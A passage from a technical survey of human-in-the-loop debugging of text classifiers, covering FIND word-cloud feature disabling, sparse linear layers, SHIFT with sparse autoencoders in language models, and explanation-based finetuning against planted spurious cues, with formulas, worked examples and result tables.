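2. For every training text, trace each feature back to the words that produced its value. In a convolutional network, this leads to the n-gram that scored highest.
3. Collect the n-grams for each feature in a word cloud, with larger type for those that produce higher values.
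4. Ask people which class the word cloud suggests, and let them answer that it could be either.
5. Compare the majority's answer with the final layer's weights. If the network uses the feature as evidence for a class that the majority did not choose, disable it.
6. Freeze the extractor and retrain the final layer on the original training texts, so that it makes better use of the remaining features.

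The second step uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a feature's value back through the network. If unit $k$ has received a relevance of $R_k$, it passes

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

to unit $j$ in the layer below, where $z_{jk}$ is how much $j$ contributed to the value of $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the division stable. A unit with contributions of 3 and 1 from two inputs therefore passes back three quarters of its relevance to the first and one quarter to the second.

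Before debugging, the final layer computes the class probabilities as $\mathrm{softmax}(Wf + b)$. Here $f$ is the list of feature values, $W$ has a row of weights for each class and a column for each feature, and $b$ is a constant for each class. The softmax function converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. FIND changes this to

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)f + b\bigr),$$

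where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The mask $Q$ starts out full of ones, and disabling a feature fills its column with zeros.

Suppose a newsgroup classifier has three features and $b$ is zero:

| Word cloud | Weight for atheism | Weight for Christianity | Majority answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "posting host", "host posting" | 1.0 | −1.0 | could be either | disabled |
| "no evidence", "evidence for" | 0.4 | −0.4 | atheism | kept |
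| "the church", "our church" | −0.75 | 0.75 | Christianity | kept |

The masked weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.0 & 0.4 & -0.75\\ -1.0 & -0.4 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.4 & -0.75\\ 0 & -0.4 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

A Christian's post with a header and a mention of church has feature values of 1, 0 and 1. Its class scores are 0.25 for atheism and −0.25 for Christianity, so the classifier gives atheism a probability of 62%. The mask changes the scores to −0.75 and 0.75, and the probability falls to 18%. An atheist's post with the header and "no evidence" is still classified correctly, but its probability of atheism drops from 94% to 69% until retraining adjusts the remaining weights.

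This has two advantages over striking out words. A word cloud draws on all the training texts, so people don't have to come across the right text by chance. People also judge every feature in one session, including those with little weight. If "host" has its own feature, they can reject it at the same time as "posting", before the classifier starts relying on it instead. Because the extractor is frozen, retraining can't create a new feature for either word.

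### Whether people can judge a feature

The first experiment tested whether word clouds let people tell good features from bad ones. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on very small training sets so that some features would be useful and others would reflect chance patterns in the data. One set had 500 Yelp restaurant reviews, labelled positive or negative, and the other had 100 Amazon product reviews, each labelled with one of four product categories.

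Ten crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each question. For the restaurant reviews, a feature scored 2 if the worker said its word cloud mostly conveyed the sentiment the network used it to predict, and −2 if it mostly conveyed the opposite. The average scores put the 30 features into three groups of ten. The table shows macro F1, which gives each class equal weight, after disabling each group. All results are averages over three networks.

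| Features disabled | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten highest rated | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten lowest rated | 0.743 | 0.821 |

Each modified network lost the same number of features, so the differences in performance come from which features it lost, and they follow the order of people's ratings. This is good evidence that people can identify the features that matter, but there is much less evidence that disabling the lowest-rated ones helps. The gain of 0.011 on restaurant reviews is small compared with a standard deviation of 0.04 across the three networks, and on product reviews even the lowest-rated features were somewhat useful.

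### Results on new text

In another experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks to separate atheist from Christian posts in 20 Newsgroups and tested them on the religion web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. They removed headers and footers first, so the networks could no longer use the header word "posting" as a shortcut. The word clouds showed the familiar reliance on people's names, with Keith, Gregg and Schneider among the prominent words for atheism.

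The crowd's answers disabled 14.33 of the 30 features on average. Macro F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages but fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts. Most of the improvement was in recognising atheist pages, where F1 rose by about 15 points from 0.567. Removing a shortcut should raise the web-page score and lower the newsgroup score, since the names are useful for classifying posts from the same newsgroups.

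Disabling features helped much less when there was no such obvious shortcut to remove. The crowd's answers led to six features being disabled in networks trained on 3,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. One of the six responded to "my ... year old" ("my 3 year old son loves this"), which often appears in positive reviews but doesn't make a review positive. Macro F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of mixed products, but fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing reviews. Most of the networks' features were already relevant to sentiment, so disabling the others could not help much.

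Neither test included a comparison group of networks with the same number of randomly chosen features disabled, so some of the gain on new text might come from using a smaller network or from retraining its final layer. Given the results of the first experiment, though, the choice of features probably mattered.

### Measuring gender bias

The remaining experiment used FIND to reduce gender bias, with two measures that Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, had defined for toxicity classifiers. The first, FPED, is the false-positive gap that Liu and Avci reported for identity terms:

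$$\mathrm{FPED} = \sum_{t \in T} \lvert \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t \rvert,$$

where FPR is the overall false-positive rate and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ is the rate on texts that mention group $t$. FNED is the same sum for false negatives. In FIND, the groups are texts with male terms, such as "he" or "dad", and texts with female terms, such as "she" or "wife".

The first task was to decide whether a short biography describes a surgeon or a nurse. "Nurse" is the positive class, so a false positive is a surgeon misclassified as a nurse. Suppose the false positive rate is 5% for male surgeons, 30% for female surgeons and 10% overall. FPED adds the differences between each group's rate and the overall rate, so it is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. This is also the gap between the rates for women and men.

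The sum equals that gap only when the overall rate lies between the two group rates. The overall rate may fall outside that range when many texts mention neither gender. If a classifier wrongly flags 20% of the harmless texts about men, 20% of those about women and 10% of all harmless texts, FPED is 0.20 even though the classifier treats the two groups alike.

For the biographies, the word clouds did what they were supposed to do:

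| Biographies | Features disabled | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Crowd's choices | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| One annotator, stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |

The crowd kept features that combined gender with the occupation, such as those responding to "his surgical expertise" or "she supervises nursing students". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspected that these features still carried bias, so they asked one annotator to disable every feature whose prominent n-grams contained a gender word, even if they also described the occupation. The annotator disabled barely more features than the crowd had, but this reduced both measures considerably further, with almost no additional loss in F1.

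### How the crowd's choices increased the bias

The same procedure backfired when applied to abusive language detection. The networks were trained on about 10,000 texts from a Twitter collection on which classifiers tend to learn to treat texts about women as abusive. Crowd workers labeled the word clouds "abusive", "non-abusive" or "it could be either". On average, 12 features were disabled based on their answers.

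| Abusive language | Features disabled | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 | F1 for abusive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 | 0.682 |
| Crowd's choices | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 | 0.671 |
| One annotator, stricter rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 | 0.614 |

The crowd's choices raised FPED by about 0.07, more than the variation between networks, and also made the networks slightly less accurate. The rise in FNED was too small to mean much. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also found increased gender bias when they tested the networks on Wikitoxic, a separate collection of Wikipedia comments.

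The workers had clear instructions not to treat gender words as a sign of either class. But many features responded to n-grams that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". A worker who ignores "girls" still sees "terrible" and correctly answers "abusive". That answer agrees with the network's weights, so the feature stays enabled. None of the three options let a worker mark a feature as right about one word and wrong about another.

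Keeping these features explains why the bias survived, but not why it grew. The final layer may have given them more weight after losing others. Suppose a four-word filter adds 1.0 for "girls" in the second position and 1.0 for "terrible" in the fourth. The feature is 2.0 for "these girls are terrible" and 1.0 for "these girls are funny". Suppose also that the network flags a text when the feature times its weight exceeds 0.8. With a weight of 0.5, the network flags only the first text. If retraining raises the weight to 0.9 to make up for the disabled features, it flags both.

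Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also report only the two sums, so some of the rise in FPED could reflect more false alarms on texts about either gender compared with texts that mention neither.

The annotator's stricter "brutal" rule disabled 18 of the 30 features. It reduced both measures on the Twitter texts, but neither result was significantly better than both alternatives, as both had been on the biographies. On Wikitoxic, FNED fell and FPED stayed close to its original value. Macro F1 dropped by one point on Wikitoxic and four points on the Twitter texts. F1 for abusive texts on Twitter fell by almost seven points, so the macro figure understates the loss for a moderator.

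The rule also left little room for human judgement. Once the researchers had decided that any gender word disqualifies a feature, a program with their list of gender terms could probably have made most of the same choices. People were needed earlier, to look at the remaining word clouds and work out what the crowd's answers had missed. Another useful control would be to disable 18 random features and measure how much bias falls. Dixon and colleagues used a similar control when they reduced bias by adding 4,620 harmless Wikipedia texts with identity terms. They trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen texts, and its results on template sentences did not improve.

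### Limits of the method

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that when one feature detects several patterns, as the mixed features do, the mask can only keep or remove all of them together. They suggest combining FIND with methods that put different patterns in different features. Sparse autoencoders have a similar aim. They rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features that are easier to interpret.

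The results were weaker for recurrent networks, here a type of LSTM. Each feature in these networks had two word clouds, one for words that raised its value and one for words that lowered it. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten highest-rated features left macro F1 almost unchanged (0.798, compared with 0.799), while disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. People's ratings therefore failed to identify the features that mattered most. The word clouds may have misrepresented what the features do, or several features may have carried the same information, in which case disabling one wouldn't remove a shortcut.

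The work grows with the number of features. At ten answers per feature, a network with 30 features needs 300 answers, but BERT passes 768 features to its final layer and would need 7,680. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues propose disabling BERT's attention heads instead, since there are fewer of them. The code that Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni released supports only convolutional networks. Lertvittayakumjorn's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, describes the framework as one for "simple deep text classifiers".

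The word clouds can also reveal sensitive passages from the training texts to the people inspecting them, which matters if a hospital wants outsiders to check a classifier trained on patients' records.

### Fewer features to inspect

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, offer a way to reduce the number of features. They keep BERT's extractor and replace its final layer with one that uses only a few features. For a simple numerical output $y$, the new weights $\beta$ minimise

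$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\Bigl(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Bigr),$$

where $X$ holds the features of $N$ training texts, $\beta_0$ is a constant, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ divides it between two parts. The first part penalises squared weights, which shrinks large weights most. The second penalises absolute values, which can push small weights to exactly zero. If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, a purely absolute penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ turns weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05 into 0.7, 0.2 and 0. For classification, they use a version of the same method suited to class labels.

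From a series of such layers, they chose the one with the fewest features among those within 5% of the best validation accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy on test sets where guessing scores 50%. "Top five" means the layer could use only the five features with the largest weights.

| Task | Standard layer, all features | Standard layer, top five | Sparse layer, all its features | Sparse layer, top five |
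|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 91.5 | 53.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Insults | 72.7 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 |
| Obscene comments | 80.4 | 50.0 | 77.3 | 72.4 |
| Severely toxic comments | 71.5 | 50.0 | 67.6 | 50.0 |

Inspecting the top five features of a standard layer reveals almost nothing about its decisions. With a sparse layer, five features account for nearly all of the accuracy in the first three tasks, although they aren't enough for severe toxicity.

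Wong and colleagues also made word clouds for these features by applying LIME to each feature instead of the final prediction, then averaging each word's score over many texts. In a toxicity classifier with a sparse layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for features that signal toxicity. They made up only 7.5% of the clouds for the standard layer's ten most heavily weighted features, so the bias was much harder to see there.

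Wong and colleagues then examined a second classifier, which its developers had trained to avoid this bias. Identity words no longer counted as signs of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the clouds for features that signal harmless text. To check this, they added "christianity" to toxic sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. This changed the label to "non-toxic" for 74.4% of the sentences with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the standard layer. The word clouds had therefore exposed a real fault in the developers' original classifier, where an attempt to remove one bias had created the opposite one.

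This partly solves the problem of inspecting BERT's 768 features, because ten word clouds would need 100 answers instead of 7,680. But Wong and colleagues ran their crowd studies only on image classifiers, so those studies didn't test whether people can judge the text clouds correctly. Wong and colleagues also didn't disable text features and retrain the final layer, which is what FIND does.

Retraining could be a problem because BERT's features overlap. On film reviews, the standard layer still scored 91.3% without its top five features, so the remaining features contain nearly all the information it needs. If someone disables a faulty feature in a sparse layer and refits the layer, the new fit may use another feature with the same fault from the hundreds that nobody has inspected. In FIND's small networks, people had already inspected all 30 features. With BERT, they would have to inspect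 each newly selected feature after retraining.

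## Disabling sparse features inside language models

FIND's mask could only keep or remove a whole feature, even one that responded to both "girls" and "terrible". If such a feature could be split into narrower ones, a person could remove the part about women and keep the part about abuse. Sparse autoencoders are meant to split features this way inside language models, and a debugging method called SHIFT uses the narrower features to repair classifiers.

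### Why one hidden unit responds to several patterns

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A language model represents many more concepts than it has hidden units, so concepts have to share units. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across many units.

Suppose a newsgroup classifier has only two hidden units. A header word sets them to (1, 0), a word about evidence to (−0.5, 0.87) and a word about church to (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit changes for all three, so its word cloud would mix header words with words about religion. But each pattern still has a distinct direction. The dot product of an activation with each direction is 1 for the pattern that is present and −0.5 for the other two. Replacing negative results with zero leaves only the correct pattern.

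A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from unlabelled text. It takes the model's activations $x$ at one word and rewrites them as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is an error term for whatever the features fail to capture. Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, which keeps most of them at zero for any given word. Disabling a feature sets its $f_i$ to zero. This subtracts $f_i v_i$ from the activations and leaves everything else, including the error term, as it was.

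### Training on male professors and female nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT and tested it on a deliberately extreme case. They trained a classifier on short biographies, using only those of male professors and female nurses. In these texts, "he" is as good a sign of a professor as "university", and no training example shows which of the two the developer wants the classifier to use.

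The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, which they left unchanged. They had trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each at many points in the model. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature matters, by how far the classifier's loss on the correct label would change if the feature were zero. Testing hundreds of thousands of features one by one would take too long, so Marks and colleagues used an approximation based on integrated gradients. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
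2. Have a person inspect each of these features, using the texts that activate it most and the words whose probability changes most without it. The person decides whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the same biased biographies.

Marks and colleagues judged the 67 features themselves and removed 55. One removed feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made the model more likely to write "husband" or "née". A feature they kept responded to nursing words such as "RN".

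The table shows percent accuracy on biographies divided equally among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the gender column, "professor" is the correct answer for every man and "nurse" for every woman, so a classifier that ignores gender scores 50%. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
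|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons disabled, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 sparse features disabled, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

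These figures can be used to calculate where the errors were, because every answer about a male nurse or female professor matches either the profession or the gender pattern, never both. The original classifier was correct for about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of male nurses and female professors. With SHIFT and retraining, these accuracies were about 95% and 91%.

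Retraining could have undone the repair, since gender still helped predict the labels in the training data. In BERT, the remaining features held nearly all the information in the removed ones. Here, the gender score fell from 54.0% to 52.0% during retraining, so the 55 disabled features must have carried nearly all the gender information that the linear layer could use.

The autoencoders mattered because Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the individual neurons (single hidden units) when they tried to judge them in the same way. For the neuron row, they instead had a program choose 55 neurons using gender labels, and the result was still far worse than SHIFT's. In a separate test, raters gave the most influential sparse features for this task an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability and the most influential neurons 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers,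 so the scores are weak evidence of what other people would understand.

A program used gender labels to pick the 55 features with the largest effect on gender predictions. Disabling those features gave the same average accuracy as disabling the ones the researchers chose, but accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for the researchers' choices. The researchers didn't use labels that separate gender from profession, but they knew gender was the shortcut because they had built the training set around it. Someone without that knowledge might have kept some of the features the researchers disabled.

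### How much a simpler correction achieves

The keyword row shows a fairly strong competitor to SHIFT. Marks and colleagues wrote down 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and let the classifier use only a biography's similarity to each word. This closed more than two thirds of the gap between the original classifier and the oracle, without an autoencoder or any features to inspect. However, the developer must know which concepts should matter, whereas a developer using SHIFT only has to judge the concepts the classifier already uses.

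Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) provide another reason for caution in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They disabled gender features in the same model using different sets of autoencoders. Profession accuracy rose from 59% to 88% with all 16 autoencoders from the original setup, and to 86% with only the autoencoder for the model's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers the model looks up for a word before taking context into account, so a feature there can respond only to the word itself.

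Most of the improvement in this task therefore didn't require context-dependent features. Single words such as "she" or a first name easily reveal gender in a biography, and deleting them might work nearly as well as disabling features. A better test of sparse features would use a shortcut that no list of words can describe, such as a writing style.

A better autoencoder can also simplify the job. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% with a single autoencoder of a newer type that allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

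### Replacing the person with a score

In the same 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each feature was related to gender and to profession. They compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples and adjusted its instructions where the two differed. Agreement afterwards was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's most common mistake was missing a relation.

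Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, dispense with a judge altogether. They train a separate classifier to predict gender, find the features that matter most to it, and set those to zero in the biased profession classifier. The main results disable 20 features. The score is the accuracy gained as a share of the gain possible:

$$S = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}},$$

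where $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is accuracy before the features are disabled, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Applied to the table above, the formula gives SHIFT without retraining 26.6 / 31.1, or 0.86. The keyword classifier would get 0.69 and the neurons 0.44.

An automated score lets researchers compare hundreds of autoencoders, but it is no longer evidence about human debugging. The procedure needs gender labels, so someone must already know what the shortcut is. A feature can also raise the score even if no person would recognise it as gendered. Karvonen and colleagues report that people and a language model found the selected features interpretable and related to the right concept. That supports using the score to rank autoencoders, but it doesn't test whether a person looking at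 an unlabelled list would reject the right features.

The score uses average accuracy, so it also doesn't reflect differences between groups. The 55 features that Marks and colleagues chose by hand and the 55 chosen with gender labels both score 0.86, even though their worst-group accuracy differs by 13 points.

### Larger models

The gender shortcut was weaker in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on male professors and female nurses in 2024, it relied mostly on profession, with accuracy on balanced data of 86% for profession and 64% for gender. With some training settings, gender accuracy was below 55%. They therefore chose settings that strengthened the shortcut and reversed the test, disabling profession features to make the classifier better at predicting gender, a change no developer would want in practice. The best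 autoencoder raised gender accuracy to 83% and lowered profession accuracy to 65%. This shows that sparse features can separate the two concepts in a larger model.

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. With most autoencoder designs, removal scores on Gemma-2-2B got worse as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They saw the same trend in publicly released autoencoders with up to a million features for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A larger autoencoder may divide gender into many narrow features, so disabling 20 of them would leave the rest active. A person would find each narrow feature easier to describe but would have to judge more of them.

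The Matryoshka autoencoder learns broad and narrow features together, and its removal scores generally improved with size. Its advantage over other designs did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks, though they don't list shortcut removal among them.

Another problem is that the features depend on chance. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) cites evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn quite different features if their random starting weights differ. Two developers debugging the same classifier could then receive different lists of features to judge, and one list might lack a feature that exposes the fault.

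To reduce this variation, Brzozowski and Chung constrain the two directions that an autoencoder learns for each feature, one for detecting it and one for writing it back into the activations, so that their product equals one. This made features more consistent between training runs and improved removal scores on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level they tried. But more consistent features don't always make a shortcut easier to remove. On Gemma-2-2B, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training when about 110 or fewer features were active per word, and better when more were active.

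### A gendered feature that carries occupation

A narrow feature can still combine a shortcut with legitimate evidence. For example, a classifier that separates actors from journalists might learn to associate women with acting. The word "actress" indicates both the occupation and the gender. The autoencoder could represent it with two features, one for acting and one for women, but the penalty favours using a single feature for "actress". The general acting feature may then respond to "actor" and "theatre" but not to "actress". This effect is called feature absorption, and *SAEBench* measures it with a simpler concept, the first letter of a word.

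Suppose the direction of the "actress" feature is 0.8 times the direction for acting plus 0.6 times the direction for women, and the final layer gives each direction a weight of 1. The feature then adds 1.4 to the score for "actor", of which 0.8 is legitimate and 0.6 comes from gender. Disabling the feature removes the 0.6 but also the legitimate 0.8, so a biography whose only reference to acting is the word "actress" has no evidence left for "actor".

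Retraining helps if the biography contains other signs of the occupation, such as "theatre", that the final layer can weight more heavily. A similar effect may explain why retraining after SHIFT raised profession accuracy by 4.6 points. A developer could instead subtract only the part of the feature that points in the direction for women, but finding that direction usually requires gender labels, which SHIFT is meant to work without.

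People may also miss that a feature is mixed. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often described features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. If a feature responds to "she" in texts about hospitals, a rater could similarly label it "healthcare" and keep it.

### Shortcut information in the error term

The error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations that Marks and colleagues studied. People cannot inspect it as a list of features, and disabling features does not remove it.

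The classifier with two hidden units shows how a shortcut can end up in the error term. If a post contains both a header word and a church word, the activation is their sum, (0.5, −0.87). The method described earlier gives 0.5 for header, 0.5 for church and a negative value for evidence, which is set to zero. The two active features add up to (0.25, −0.43), which is half of the activation, and the other half goes into the error term. Disabling the header feature therefore subtracts only 0.5 from the first unit, although the header word added 1.

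Muhamed and colleagues tested a severe version of this problem by cutting the autoencoders for Pythia-70M to an eighth of their size, which moves whatever the missing features represented into the error term. They also used five biographies as search queries to find similar text, then trained the autoencoders further on it. The table shows percent accuracy on the balanced biographies.

| Autoencoders | Worst group, features disabled | Worst group, after retraining | Gender, after retraining |
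|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 76.0 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Full size, trained further | 88.5 | 89.5 | 51.9 |
| One eighth | 48.6 | 57.1 | 68.8 |
| One eighth, trained further | 78.8 | 88.5 | 52.1 |

With the reduced autoencoders, retraining left the gender score at 68.8%. The linear layer could still use gender information that no available feature represented, and doing so improved its fit to the biased training data. Training the autoencoders further on relevant text nearly eliminated the problem, which suggests that developers should check whether an autoencoder covers the kind of text their classifier handles.

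Further training of the full-size autoencoders made little difference once the linear layer had been retrained. Better features may also not explain all of the 12.5-point gain before retraining. Muhamed and colleagues say they chose features using gender labels and tuned how many to disable, but their 76.0% is the same figure that Marks and colleagues got by judging features themselves.

Another approach is to analyse the error directly. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) train a series of autoencoders, each of which learns to reconstruct what the previous ones left over. They also combine autoencoders that differ only in their starting weights. They report that such combinations can remove shortcuts better than a single autoencoder. But each added autoencoder gives a person more features to inspect, and autoencoders with different starting weights may contain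 several versions of the same gender feature.

Discarding the error term altogether is not a safe alternative. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors from the main stream of activations, the model's performance on a grammar test dropped sharply. A developer who has gender labels can at least check whether the error term contains gender information by training a small classifier to predict gender from that term alone. If the classifier scores well above 50% on balanced data, disabling features will leave behind some information that the shortcut could use.

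## Training a model to write explanations as a defence against shortcuts

Most of the corrections described so far depend on someone judging a word, a rule, a training example or a hidden feature. Self-rationalization, training a model to write an explanation together with its label, requires no such judgement. People explain the correct labels of the training texts in ordinary sentences, and the model learns to write similar explanations. BabbleLabble also collected written explanations, but it turned them into labelling rules instead of training a model to write them.

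When a model is trained to write explanations, nobody inspects what it has learned. This isn't debugging by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's definition, because people never respond to an explanation of the model. But it uses the same kind of human knowledge as debugging, and it could weaken a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

### Why it might work, and why it might not

Suppose an atheist asks for evidence of miracles in a newsgroup post whose header contains the word "posting". A classifier trained only on labels can classify this post correctly from "posting" alone. If it also has to write "The writer doubts miracles because there is no evidence for them", the header is little help. A shortcut that separates two classes gives the model at most one bit about each text, much less than it needs to write a sentence about a particular post. Because the model has to use the content to write the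 explanation, it may also use it to choose the label.

Nothing forces it to do so. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it. If the label comes first, the probability of a label $y$ and an explanation $e$ for a text $x$ is

$$P(y, e \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\,P(e \mid x, y).$$

The label depends only on the text, as in an ordinary classifier, and the model writes the explanation to fit the label. Explanations can help only during training, by changing parameters that the label also depends on. If the explanation comes first, the probability is

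$$P(e, y \mid x) = P(e \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, e).$$

The label can now depend on the explanation, but it can also depend directly on the text. The model can therefore write an explanation about miracles and still predict the label from the word "posting".

The shortcut can also influence the explanation. The toy classifier gave the Christian's post containing "posting" and "church" a score of 0.5, or a 62% probability of atheism. Suppose a new model first writes an explanation that fits one of the two labels, then chooses the matching label 95% of the time. If the explanation fits Christianity 90% of the time, the probability of atheism falls to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 14%. If "posting" affects the explanation too, so that it fits Christianity only 40% of the time, the probability is 59%. The model is then nearly as likely to choose the wrong label as before, and it usually gives a plausible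 reason for the mistake.

Another problem is that a label may take one word and an explanation 20, so most of the training signal can concern the wording of the explanation. A small model may then learn to write explanations but classify texts less accurately.

### Cues planted in the training data

*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng et al., 2023) tested models that write an explanation before giving a label. The four tasks were all binary: choosing the more sensible of two sentences, checking a claim, deciding whether one sentence entails another, and recognising offensive posts.

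For each task, they selected 1,000 training examples so that a cue, meaning a pattern irrelevant to the task, appeared in all 500 examples with one label and none of the 500 with the other. The four main cues were a text longer than the median, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two groups that a program had formed by sorting the texts by overall similarity. A person could not express the last cue by marking words.

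They trained one model on labels alone and another on explanations and labels, then tested both on 500 examples in which the cue no longer predicted the label. They did the same with training data that had no planted cue. The table shows percent accuracy for the largest version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Rows with a cue show averages over the four cues.

| Training | Sensible sentence | Claims | Entailment | Offensive posts |
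|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue, labels only | 97.0 | 84.2 | 91.6 | 79.0 |
| No cue, with explanations | 95.6 | 85.0 | 89.2 | 75.0 |
| Planted cue, labels only | 91.9 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 67.9 |
| Planted cue, with explanations | 91.7 | 79.1 | 84.4 | 70.4 |

Training the model to write explanations prevented much of the damage for claims and entailment. On entailment, the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue fell from 0.49 to 0.18. The similarity-group cue lowered entailment accuracy to 70.6% with labels alone, but accuracy with explanations was 89.2%, the same as without a cue.

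The protection was far from complete. When all the long posts in the training data were offensive, accuracy was 50.4% for the model trained on labels alone and 53.4% for the model trained with explanations, so both were close to guessing. In the task of choosing the more sensible sentence, there was little for explanations to correct because the model had barely learned the cues.

Ludan and colleagues measure robustness mainly by how far accuracy drops when they plant a cue. This can make explanations look more useful than they are, because a model that starts out less accurate has less accuracy to lose. For offensive posts, explanations reduced the drop by 6.5 points but raised accuracy with the cue planted by only 2.5 points.

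The problem is much worse in small models. T5, with 220 million parameters, lost 18.5 points of accuracy on entailment when trained on labels and 10.5 when trained with explanations, so it counts as more robust with explanations. But its final accuracy with explanations was 45.2%, which is worse than guessing, compared with 68.2% with labels.

The next table therefore shows how explanations changed accuracy itself, in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks.

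| Model | Parameters | Change without a cue | Change with a planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 110 million | −20.9 | −6.2 |
| T5 | 220 million | −19.0 | −12.3 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | −5.4 | +0.5 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | −13.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | −6.4 | +5.1 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | −5.1 | +8.4 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | −1.8 | +6.3 |

Without a cue, explanations lowered average accuracy in every model, although the drop was small for the largest. With a cue, they clearly helped only the larger models. Curie gained more than the larger Davinci, so the gain did not keep growing with size.

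### How much the wording matters

Ludan and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by giving each training example an explanation from another example with the same label. On the claims and entailment tasks, with three of the cues, training with the real explanations raised GPT-3's accuracy by an average of 10.25 points over training with labels alone, and the mismatched ones raised it by 2.85. Just over a quarter of the gain didn't require a relevant explanation. The researchers suggest that writing any explanation may distract the model from the cue, but they didn't test this.

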